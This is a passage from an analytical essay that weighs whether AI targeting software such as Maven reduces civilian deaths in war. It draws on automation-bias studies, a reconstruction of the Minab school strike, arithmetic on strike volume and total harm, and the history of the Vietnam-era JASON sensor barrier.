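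The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* also reports the military's position that human analysts make the final decision. The military and the anonymous officers mainly disagree about how officers used the list. If the military is right, analysts gave each target a real second check, but if the anonymous officers are right, the human review was close to a formality and did little to protect the people on the list.

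Some of the deaths were not caused by identification errors, so making Lavender more accurate would not have prevented them. The magazine cites reports that Israel raised the number of civilians it would accept killing in a strike on a senior Hamas member from one to 15.

### Experiments on automation bias

Defenders of targeting software usually answer figures like these by pointing out that a person checks the output. How well this check works depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. French cites a review by Mary Cummings of MIT that describes two older studies of pilots. In the first, commercial pilots used a planning tool that sometimes made bad suggestions. Given a computer's plan, 40 per cent thought about the problem less or not at all, and deferred to the bad suggestions even though they could have investigated them.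 In the second, military pilots tended to accept a program's "optimal" route, even though they could always have improved it significantly.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice labelled as coming from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the effects may differ in size at a military headquarters. The pattern is still a concern for armies, because a short training course could lead a wary officer to rely on AI too much.

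*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a decision closer to the one at issue here. Participants judged whether each of a series of briefly shown images contained enemies or civilians. A robot then gave a random answer. When its answer differed from theirs, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The images were hard to judge, which probably made participants more likely to defer to the robot. But analysts are also most likely to want the software's help with hard cases.

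Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave a chatbot's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. Targeting is a different task, but the doctors knew their subject and had been warned about the tool, and a military would say roughly the same of its reviewers.

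These results change how one should read the Maven figures from 2024. Suppose an analyst who gets 16 objects in 100 wrong works with software that gets 40 wrong. If she accepts half of the software's errors, they will make 20 mistakes together, four more than she would have made alone, even if she adds none of her own. The software still helps if it analyses images that she would never have had time to open. So a fair test of premise 2 has to measure the analyst and the software working together, at the speed they actually work.

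Sources disagree about how well people and software perform together inside Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that users can validate the labels AI gives to objects, and suggests the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. Manson is more worried. She accepts that commanders make the final decision, but GZERO Media (2026) reports her view that the process leading up to it now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that technology may start to drive human decisions even under tight guardrails. None of the three gives an error rate for reviewers. The experiments make Manson's worry more plausible because they show how people treat a machine's suggestion when checking it takes effort.

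### The case for AI that protects civilians

Software may still reduce mistakes. In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, Thorne (2020), an Air Force officer, argues that AI could help with identification and with estimates of incidental harm. He cites the experience of Lucas Kunce, a Marine whose team killed a civilian because they mistook the shoe in his hand for a grenade. Better recognition might have saved that man. Thorne also thinks analysts settle for a strike plan that is good enough, while software could search for the one that harms the fewest people. The official method for estimating harm does let an analyst stop at the first level that gives a low estimate, so there is room for improvement.

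Palantir's Collateral Concern Check has a similar aim. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians gather. The search always includes the no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, customers can add other sources, such as phone locations, recent photographs or reports from aid workers. Customers also choose the radius and the number of checks.

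This tool would have caught some of the past failures but not others. In Belgrade, a search of the official lists would have found no embassy nearby, though phone locations or recent reports might have. In Kunduz, the planned target was correct and the error happened in the air, so a check at headquarters wouldn't have stopped it. The Kabul team was following a moving car, and the tool is best suited to fixed sites whose records are old, such as the school in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the school as once part of a naval compound.

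Lauren Spink, a researcher at the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries "improve their track record". She wants software that predicts how a weapon will damage water or power supplies and accounts for local building materials and terrain, but she wants humans to remain accountable. She also sees a tension between AI's speed and the time needed to study who lives near a target. She cites Gaza, where Israel reportedly used AI to keep up the pace of strikes after it exhausted its existing list of targets.

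The retired general David Deptula likes these tools too, but thinks they suit some wars better than others. In 2015, planners told him it could take more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved, and faster checking would have helped them. He says he wouldn't use such tools against an invasion of Taiwan, where there might be thousands of targets a day and, he believes, fewer civilians nearby. An anonymous Pentagon official quoted in the same article disagrees, saying the risk to civilians is much higher when a military relies on speed. If the official is right, militaries could end up skipping the checks in the wars where civilians are most at risk.

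Premise 2 is therefore easiest to defend for particular checks, such as a no-strike alarm on an aircraft, and hardest for software that proposes people as targets. French's argument that the kind of error matters as well as the number applies to all of this software. Her example is a medical program that makes fewer mistakes than medics but consistently underestimates one group's chances of survival. Analysts in different offices usually make different mistakes, but a detector that confuses a common farm truck with a launcher will do so wherever that truck appears, until someone notices and retrains it.

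An engineer could learn a lot about her product from a fairly cheap trial. She could give two groups of analysts the same old target files, some with planted errors such as a moved embassy or a closed warehouse, and let only one group use the software. Both groups would have to work at wartime speed, because reviewers with a whole afternoon will catch errors they would miss in 20 seconds.

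## Checking whether the safeguards work: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Most of the dead were children. The strike is a good test of the claim that targeting software catches errors, because the original mistake was an outdated record of a building, the kind of error software should be good at finding.

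The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of it has reached the public only through other outlets' summaries of the original reports.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. The school could also be found without satellite images, since Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

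The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the military with information about foreign forces, still described the site as a Guard facility. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that CENTCOM officers used DIA data to create the strike coordinates.

At least one analyst recorded in 2019 that the naval facility seemed to have become a school, according to a letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) that summarises the press reports. But the analyst entered this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database staff use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, and nobody updated the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets didn't know the building was a school.

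The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

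The wrong entry probably weakened a second safeguard, the no-strike list. The database search that feeds the list wouldn't return a building recorded as a Guard facility, so checking the target against the list would have found nothing unless someone had added the school from another source. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon, told AP that the list was well known to be out of date and that staff cuts stopped his office's work on updating it.

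### The warnings to check again

In July, CNN reported that the military's own databases had warned commanders that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats the finding that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school, so missing information does not fully explain the strike. Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

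Yuan (2026) gives more detail in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese-language summary for the news agency Xinhua. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that staff had to update information about Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Officers and analysts prioritised "high-tier" targets, which were mobile threats such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, they still hadn't updated the intelligence on many lower-tier targets, including the school, and some of it was ten years old.

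Accounts differ on where the warnings appeared. Yuan names the two databases, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says they were embedded in the Pentagon's target-development platform. Neither account says that Maven displayed them. Where the warnings appeared matters to an engineer who joins databases, because a program can copy a site's coordinates without the note that they need checking.

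The warnings were also general, indicating that the information was old but not that this particular building was a school. An officer who sees the same message on hundreds of entries learns little about any one of them and may come to treat it as a formality. But the requested check would probably have shown an analyst a recent image of a school courtyard.

The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether the command used the optional vetting process. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find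 people for the jobs.

The warnings are also relevant to the legal duty of precaution, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites. A commander can argue that time was short, but it is harder to argue that checking wasn't feasible when warnings in the database called for it and, according to the U.S. Senate letter, the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

### The strike and the death toll

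The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to AP, staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. and phoned parents to collect their children early. One father collected his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes after leaving. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AP could not independently establish the number of missiles, but its analysis of satellite images shows hits on at least five buildings in the compound.

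Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the lowest, from Minab's prosecutor, who counted 120 students and 26 teachers among the 156 dead. The UN mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. AP reports that Airwars identified the same numbers of people and thinks the full toll could be as high as 168. CNN gives the highest figure, 182, citing Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers. AP reports that state media gave 168 as the total, so CNN's figure may count some people twice.

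### The unpublished inquiry

A general from outside CENTCOM led the Pentagon's inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April. Lawmakers say CENTCOM has held on to it since. The 25 senators demanded the full report by 20 July. On 24 July, one of them, Tim Kaine (2026), asked what formal procedure lets an analyst report a concern about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. Any engineer building these systems should ask the same questions.

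In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told colleagues the public wouldn't see the report before the midterm elections on 3 November. According to DeCamp, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. On 23 October, EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon still hadn't announced a release date.

The US government has come close to accepting responsibility for the strike but has not done so. In the summer President Trump told reporters "I don't think it was us", and later said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

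The secrecy also affects safety. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the findings from the inquiry's interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid mistakes.

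### Blaming people and blaming AI

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts missed small changes in satellite images, and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. Officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

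Bloomberg reached a different conclusion in September, after speaking to people involved in the internal review. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the failures they described: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' summary, Maven included the school's site among its recommended targets for the first day of the war. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

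Albergotti's sources explain how the record came to be wrong, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught the error, so the two accounts are mostly compatible. They disagree over whether AI contributed at all. On that question, Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight because they knew the inquiry's findings and spoke six months later. Still, they are anonymous, and military staff may find it convenient to put some of the blame on a contractor's software.

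Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Minab suggests one way this could happen. Maven's recommendation rested on military records that still listed the site as a Guard facility, so an officer who treated it as a second opinion would in effect have been consulting the same record twice. Reviewers made a similar circular check, without AI, before the Belgrade bombing.

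The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg didn't report otherwise. The software could still have contributed to the strike through automation bias, the tendency of people to trust automated recommendations too much.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with Kunduz and Kabul and holds the Pentagon responsible. This view best fits the evidence about the warnings, since commanders chose to bypass them. An engineer can accept it and still worry about her own part, because the Pentagon will use what she builds.

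### Three design choices and who could switch them off

Three features might have stopped the strike, and different people would control each one. The last column of the table is an inference from how the military divides responsibility for targeting, because no published document sets out who controls these features.

| Feature | What it would have done at Minab | Who could probably disable or bypass it |
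|---|---|---|
| Hard block on old intelligence | Held the target until someone checked it again | A commander with power to grant waivers, or the Pentagon office that runs Maven |
| Forced image refresh | Shown the reviewer a recent image beside the old one | CENTCOM, which sets its own review procedures, or a reviewer who clicks past |
| Linked notes | Shown the analyst's 2019 remark on the target's record | The DIA, which oversees the central databases |

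A hard block would stop users from sending a target for approval, rather than just warning them, if the evidence for it was older than a set limit. This would have dealt most directly with the failure that CNN's sources described, because commanders would at least have had to ask for an exception before going ahead.

Commanders would object that a block delays strikes. Suppose 600 lower-tier targets need a fresh check, each check takes two hours and 30 analysts are available (all these numbers are invented). The work would take 1,200 hours, or four ten-hour days for each analyst. That delay is serious for mobile launchers, which may move, but analysts had updated those targets first. A fixed building would still be there four days later, though its occupants and equipment might not be. A commander could therefore have a real reason to strike early, and should state it in a signed waiver.

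Palantir's engineers could build the block, but they couldn't stop the customer from raising the age limit to ten years. They could make such a change visible, for example by logging who made it and why and showing the new limit to every reviewer.

A forced image refresh would have compared old and new images without anyone first having to suspect that the record was out of date. Albergotti reports that it's unclear whether anyone requested the usual computer comparison for the Minab site. People working from the old record had little reason to, since the comparison was what should have made them doubt the record. If the comparison had run automatically, someone might have noticed the fence and the separate entrance, though the reviewer would still have needed time to look.

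Of the three features, linked notes would delay a hurried commander least, because the remark already existed and takes seconds to read. The reviewer would also have learned from a linked note that the building appeared to be a school, whereas the database warnings only flagged the information as old. But Palantir and CENTCOM couldn't have linked the remark without access to the tool that held it, and the reviewer would have had to take one analyst's comment seriously when the official record contradicted it. The best design would therefore combine the features, so that an unresolved note about civilian use blocked the target until somebody answered it.

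### What the changes since the strike support

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven can't correct the authoritative databases by itself, so the same error can return in another list if nobody changes the original record.

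Someone who favours staying would see the strike as mainly a failure of data integration, which engineers know how to fix. Better software could have connected the 2019 note to the record and compared the images. Van Roo proposed a similar check two weeks after the strike, and the reported changes to Maven are a step towards it. If every careful engineer had left Palantir in March, someone else would have had to make those changes, or they would not have been made. On this view, the old databases are the problem, and refusing to replace them leaves more schools on the target list.

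Someone who favours refusing can accept all of this and still object that commanders could ignore the new flags. The databases identified the problem in time, but senior commanders reportedly ignored them because checking would have slowed the supply of targets. Maven saved time in preparing lists, but that time didn't go into checking old targets thoroughly enough to find the school. An engineer may intend her software to give reviewers more time, but the commander decides how to use that time.

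Neither side can get an error rate from one strike. Reporters can investigate a destroyed school, but they rarely hear about a strike that a warning prevented. The databases and Maven may have stopped other mistakes. To show this, a supplier could publish, even in broad terms, how many targets its flags had removed and how many flags officers had overridden.

The missing note supports the case for staying more strongly than the ignored warnings do. Connecting databases gives an honest reviewer information she didn't have, but another alert may do little to stop a commander who has already decided not to wait. The reported changes don't include a block that commanders can't waive, so a commander under the same pressure could still approve a target based on ten-year-old intelligence.

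## Counting total harm when strikes become faster and cheaper

According to Premise 3, total harm falls because the software makes fewer mistakes per strike. This doesn't follow automatically, because the same software can let a military carry out more strikes.

### The break-even point

Deaths from mistaken strikes depend on three numbers:

deaths from mistaken strikes = number of strikes × share that are mistaken × deaths per mistake

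Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes, 10 per cent of them are mistaken, and each mistake kills five people, so 50 people die (these figures are invented). Software that halves the error rate cuts deaths to 25 if the number of strikes stays the same. At 200 strikes, deaths are back to 50, and at 300 they reach 75. If the software only cut the error rate from 10 to 9 per cent, deaths would be back to 50 at about 111 strikes.

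Incidental civilian harm adds a second term, the number of strikes on real targets multiplied by the bystanders each one kills. Suppose each of these strikes kills one bystander. With manual methods, the 90 correct strikes kill 90 bystanders, which brings the total to 140. With the better software, 100 strikes kill 25 people by mistake and 95 incidentally, for a total of 120. The break-even point falls from 200 strikes to about 117, because better identification does not reduce the number of bystanders killed in each strike on a real target.

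Policy affects this second term more than accuracy does. Commanders decide how many bystanders' deaths to accept, whether to warn people, and whether to hit places that civilians also depend on. Human Rights Activists in Iran and two partner organisations count 543 strikes on "dual-use" infrastructure, such as energy and transport systems, in *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026). A perfectly accurate program could mark such sites correctly, and commanders could still choose to strike them.

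By this calculation, engineers who build checks have a stronger case. If a no-strike warning cancels five of the ten mistaken strikes and changes nothing else, the air force carries out 95 strikes and kills 115 people. The warning reduces both the number of strikes and the share that are mistaken, so no additional strikes offset the benefit.

### How many strikes there have been

With about 20 people, the 18th Airborne Corps has matched a cell of more than 2,000 at processing targets. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, Probasco reports. Those decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so the goal isn't 1,000 strikes an hour. If 20 people had to make them all, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

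American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, using lists CENTCOM had planned in advance, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. sustains 500 daily air strikes on Iran*. The Decoder's similar figure, roughly 1,000, is the number of targets Claude suggested inside Maven that day, and forces did not necessarily strike all of them.

The White House's count of more than 13,000 targets over the 38 days averages one every four minutes. Feldstein, speaking to Klonick and colleagues, mentions a target being struck every 70 seconds. This is close to the first day's pace, but over 38 days it would have produced about 47,000 targets. The campaign slowed within days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the later pace at 300 to 500 targets a day, and The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026) cites an average of 273 a day in the two weeks before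 the April ceasefire. Army Recognition attributes the slowdown to aircraft maintenance, crew rotation, and the need to find and verify new targets. Of these, software directly helps only with finding and verifying targets.

Even so, the pace was exceptional. The United States and Israel said they hit about 4,000 targets in the first four days of bombing Iran, according to WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*. That is more than the American-led coalition hit in its first six months of bombing Islamic State. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) finds that Israel's opening bombardment of Gaza in 2023 hit about half as many.

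These figures show roughly what premise 3 would require. If Maven halved the error rate and nothing else changed, it reduced deaths from mistakes only if the military would otherwise have struck at least 6,500 targets in the same 38 days, or 171 a day. That is conceivable, since the coalition against Iraq flew roughly 100,000 sorties in six weeks in 1991 with manual planning and a very large staff. The slow start against Islamic State doesn't show what manual methods can achieve, because there were fewer targets and tighter rules. But an engineer who says the strikes would have happened anyway is making a claim about numbers like these and should be able to defend it.

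### Counts of civilian deaths in Iran

The American government has published no total for civilian deaths in Iran, as Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026) notes. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* (2026) found independent counts ranging from 1,030 to 2,362 civilians killed.

The low figure comes from the Kurdish-Iranian rights group Hengaw, which counted 7,650 dead by 8 April and classed 6,620 of them as military. Human Rights Activists in Iran documented fewer deaths but more civilians. *Between Missiles and Repression*, a report by its news agency, HRANA, lists at least 3,636 dead, including 1,701 civilians, 1,221 military personnel and 714 people the group couldn't classify. Common Dreams distrusts HRANA because the American government partly funds it, although that would more obviously be a reason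 to suspect an undercount of people killed by American bombs. The group includes only incidents supported by at least two independent sources, and it describes its totals as minimums.

HRANA's figures come to about 13 civilian deaths for every 100 documented attacks, or 19 if everyone it couldn't classify was a civilian. The rate was far higher on 9 March, the deadliest day in the first month, when almost 400 strikes killed at least 252 civilians, about 63 per 100. One mistake can also change the total considerably. The strike on the Minab school accounts for roughly a tenth of the civilian deaths HRANA counted. An air force could therefore make fewer mistakes and still kill more people if one of them hit a crowded building.

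In *Nearly 1,500 Iranian civilians killed in U.S., Israeli strikes, report says*, reposted by Spreading Justice, Airwars director Emily Tripp compared the opening weeks of the strikes on Iran with the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa. Airwars documented just under 3,000 civilian deaths in Raqqa over four months, or about 25 a day, while HRANA's count for Iran averages about 43 a day. Airwars also found at least twelve strikes in three weeks that reportedly killed more than ten civilians each, compared with fewer than 260 in eight years of American bombing in Iraq and Syria, which makes the weekly rate in Iran more than six times as high.

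Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement by a group that campaigns for weapons limits, argues that AI targeting has so far meant more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits shouldn't outweigh this record. The Iranian figures support the claim about the number of attacks. They don't show that Maven raised the death toll, because they combine American strikes with Israeli ones and mistaken strikes with incidental harm, and because nobody knows how the same war would have gone with manual methods. But they do make it hard to claim that better targeting has kept total harm low.

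### How faster targeting can lead to more strikes

Targeting software can increase total harm most directly by finding more targets. A detector that searches every satellite image will mark launchers that no analyst had time to look for, and an air force with spare aircraft can then attack them. Truthout's *Israel has dropped 4K bombs on Iran* quotes a Washington Post source who said that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. In Gaza, Israel reportedly used AI to find targets after it had exhausted its existing list. Without AI, a shortage of targets might have slowed the bombing.

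A military may also lower its threshold for striking. Commanders have a reason to save staff work for important targets when each one takes days, but when each takes minutes they can add a minor depot or a junior officer. The legal duty of proportionality should become harder to satisfy as the military advantage shrinks, but a rushed reviewer may not notice that the list now includes less valuable targets. According to Klare, the White House total included 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. That doesn't prove that the threshold fell, because planners may have wanted to hit those sites all along. To find out whether it fell, researchers would have to compare the list with the plans from before Maven.

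Speed can also raise the error rate, in which case the simple formula underestimates the harm. Human Rights Activists in Iran and its partners point out that a very high tempo leaves less time to identify targets, estimate harm and learn from earlier strikes. In the invented example, if the rush to carry out 300 strikes pushes the error rate from 5 back up to 8 per cent, mistakes kill 120 people instead of 75.

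Wars may also last longer. The legal historian Samuel Moyn makes the best-known argument for this in *Humane* (2021). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he argues, American lawyers and activists worked hard to oppose torture and civilian deaths but put much less effort into questioning whether their country should be fighting at all. Barack Obama's administration moved away from large ground wars towards drones and special forces, under rules meant to limit civilian deaths. Moyn thinks this made war easier to defend, and therefore easier to continue indefinitely. He draws on Tolstoy, whose Prince Andrei complains in *War and Peace* that chivalrous rules make war tolerable to people who would otherwise fight only for something worth dying for. Moyn worries that people who succeed in making war less cruel may stop trying to end it, though he doesn't want crueller wars.

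His argument is difficult to test. The United States fought for years in Vietnam with very heavy bombing, so a war doesn't have to be humane to be long. The public may also have tolerated drone wars more because few Americans died than because of restraint towards foreigners. And if better targeting halved the deaths per month, total deaths would rise only if the war lasted more than twice as long. Still, an engineer who compares deaths per strike, or even per month, would miss the effect of a longer war on the total. Cheaper strikes also remove one ordinary reason for stopping. CSIS reports that American forces in Iran greatly reduced the daily cost of the war by switching to much cheaper, short-range munitions.

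### Smaller bombs and shorter wars

Defenders of targeting software reasonably argue that it can reduce incidental harm, because planners who know exactly which part of a building to hit can use a smaller weapon. If this halved the bystanders killed per correct strike in the invented example, from one to a half, the break-even point would rise from about 117 strikes to about 193. But planners still have to choose the smaller weapon. HRANA lists the use of large explosive weapons in populated areas among its main concerns about the Iran campaign, and the cheaper munitions that CSIS describes weren't necessarily smaller.

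Another reply is that fast targeting shortens wars. According to Klare, American military officials see Maven's speed as an advantage because it let US forces disable Iranian forces quickly and without pause, so Iran couldn't rebuild them. The Washington Post's source, quoted by Truthout, also said that the software reduced Iran's ability to strike back. CSIS found that Iran's missile and drone launches fell rapidly after the first four days. If strikes on launchers prevented attacks on cities in the region, the people saved belong in the total, and a defender could accept more strikes for their sake. An engineer in Ukraine might say that her work is meant to enable more strikes on Russian artillery.

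But a shorter war doesn't necessarily mean fewer strikes. An air force that hits 340 targets a day for 38 days carries out about as many strikes as one that hits 100 a day for 129 days. The faster campaign kills fewer people only if it needs fewer strikes to win, or if the extra months would have brought other deaths, such as from ground fighting or hunger. Both are plausible in some wars. The war in Iran doesn't clearly support the argument, because the killing continued after the ceasefire. *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026) reports that Iran counted 18 dead after American strikes on a single night in September, four of them at a wedding. A slower campaign might have lasted even longer, but nobody can show that it would have.

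The most attractive reply is that precise strikes replace cruder bombing. A group of American scientists acted on this hope sixty years ago, and the results are unusually well documented.

### The JASON barrier

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, usually over the summer. By 1966 the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for more than a year in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, partly to stop soldiers and supplies from reaching the South. Many of the scientists thought the campaign wasn't working. According to Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, one of their reports that August concluded that planners had overestimated the effect of the bombing and that attacking a society directly tends to strengthen popular support for its government.

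A second report, *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966), proposed a barrier as an alternative. Correll, in *Igloo White*, traces the idea to the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher, who had suggested a 160-mile line of mines and barbed wire that January. The JASON version relied on aircraft and microphones. Planes would scatter small mines over the trails from the North, along with aspirin-sized bomblets that made a noise when someone stepped on them. Acoustic sensors would pick up the sounds, patrol aircraft would monitor the sensors around the clock, and other aircraft would bomb whatever had set them off. Sensors about a mile apart would detect trucks on the roads so that aircraft could bomb them too.

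The barrier was a violent targeting system. The scientists estimated that it would need 20 million mines and 10,000 cluster bombs a month. Bridger explains that they chose cluster bombs, which cover a wide area, because the sensors gave only a rough location. But the scientists hoped that cutting the supply route would reduce the fighting in the South and let the war taper off. Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the barrier, later compared it to a perfect minefield that nobody would try to cross, so nobody would get hurt.

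George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had been a president's science adviser, opposed the government's policy in Vietnam. Before he agreed to advise the team building the barrier, he telephoned the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and asked whether it could make the bombing of the North unnecessary. McNamara assured him that if the barrier succeeded, he would try to use it to stop the bombing. The four recommendations in the scientists' report were for better intelligence, a task force, faster development of mines and sensors, and ways to monitor the results, with no mention of a halt to the bombing.

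McNamara approved the project in September 1966, after a meeting at a house on Cape Cod. In *An Insider's Account*, Deitchman, who co-wrote the report, recalls that the scientists had told McNamara the project had about a one in twenty chance of success. He was writing nearly forty years later and warns that his memory may be wrong.

Others understood the plan very differently. In *Letter From the Ambassador to Laos*, Sullivan described a version that would have suspended bombing north of the barrier, and he counted this among its advantages. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, suspected that some people wanted the barrier so that the bombing could stop, and called this "completely unrealistic thinking". Robert Ginsburgh, a military officer on the National Security Council staff, complained that the scientists had judged the bombing much more strictly than their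 own proposal. His complaint had some merit, since Bridger notes that the scientists calculated the barrier's effectiveness without allowing for enemy countermeasures, which they discussed separately.

During 1967 Kistiakowsky kept pressing McNamara to stop the bombing. McNamara replied that nothing could change until the barrier had proved militarily effective. The scientists argued that the barrier could succeed politically only if the bombing stopped soon after the barrier began operating. McNamara asked for another study, which concluded that the bombing had not measurably affected Hanoi's ability to fight in the South, but the bombing went on. Meanwhile, defence contractors and military laboratories joined the barrier project, and the original scientists lost whatever control they had.

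Kistiakowsky lost his only channel for advice on policy when McNamara left office. In January 1968 he resigned from the project, saying that under existing policies it would tend to expand the war. Most of the committee shared his doubts but stayed. Another JASON member, the physicist Freeman Dyson, had refused to take part from the start. He thought it was morally better to defend a frontier than to batter a whole country, but that a defensive strategy couldn't right a war that was wrong from the beginning. He didn't condemn his friends for hoping to save lives.

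The military never built the full barrier. According to Panofsky (2006), in *The Jasons*, the Air Force diverted the equipment to help relieve the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh and support the continued bombing. Deitchman considers Khe Sanh a success because the Marines used the sensors to direct their fire. Correll reports that aircraft eventually dropped 20,000 sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. President Lyndon Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam in November 1968 to help peace talks, but American aircraft then concentrated on the trail, where the sensors helped crews find trucks.

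The case doesn't prove that the scientists increased total deaths. The bombing began before their proposal and would probably have continued without it, and the barrier never worked well enough to meet McNamara's condition. But the technology was useful both to people who wanted more bombing and to people who wanted less, and the promise to replace bombing with the barrier depended on a single official, who left. An engineer who hopes that Maven will replace cruder strikes should find out who has agreed to stop them.

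### Evidence that a tool replaces cruder strikes

The number of precise strikes rises whether they replace cruder strikes or add to them, so what matters is whether cruder strikes fall by about as much. In the invented example below, each cruder strike kills an average of 1.4 civilians, the earlier figure for manual methods, and each precise strike kills an average of 0.725, the earlier figure for better software and smaller bombs.

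| | Cruder strikes | Precise strikes | Total strikes | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 0 | 100 | 140 |
| The tool replaces cruder strikes | 20 | 80 | 100 | 86 |
| The tool adds to them | 90 | 110 | 200 | 206 |

A supplier could boast of the precision of its strikes in either of the last two rows.

Useful evidence would start with a plan, written before the tool arrives, that names the strikes or weapons the tool will replace and who has the power to cut them. The military would then have to publish its total strikes and the weight of bombs it drops, by month and region. A fall in these totals after the tool arrived would be encouraging, but the war might have become quieter. A better test would be to introduce the tool in some commands before others and compare units facing similar fighting. If cruder strikes fell first in the units that had the tool, and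 total strikes didn't rise, the most likely explanation would be that the tool's strikes had replaced the cruder ones.

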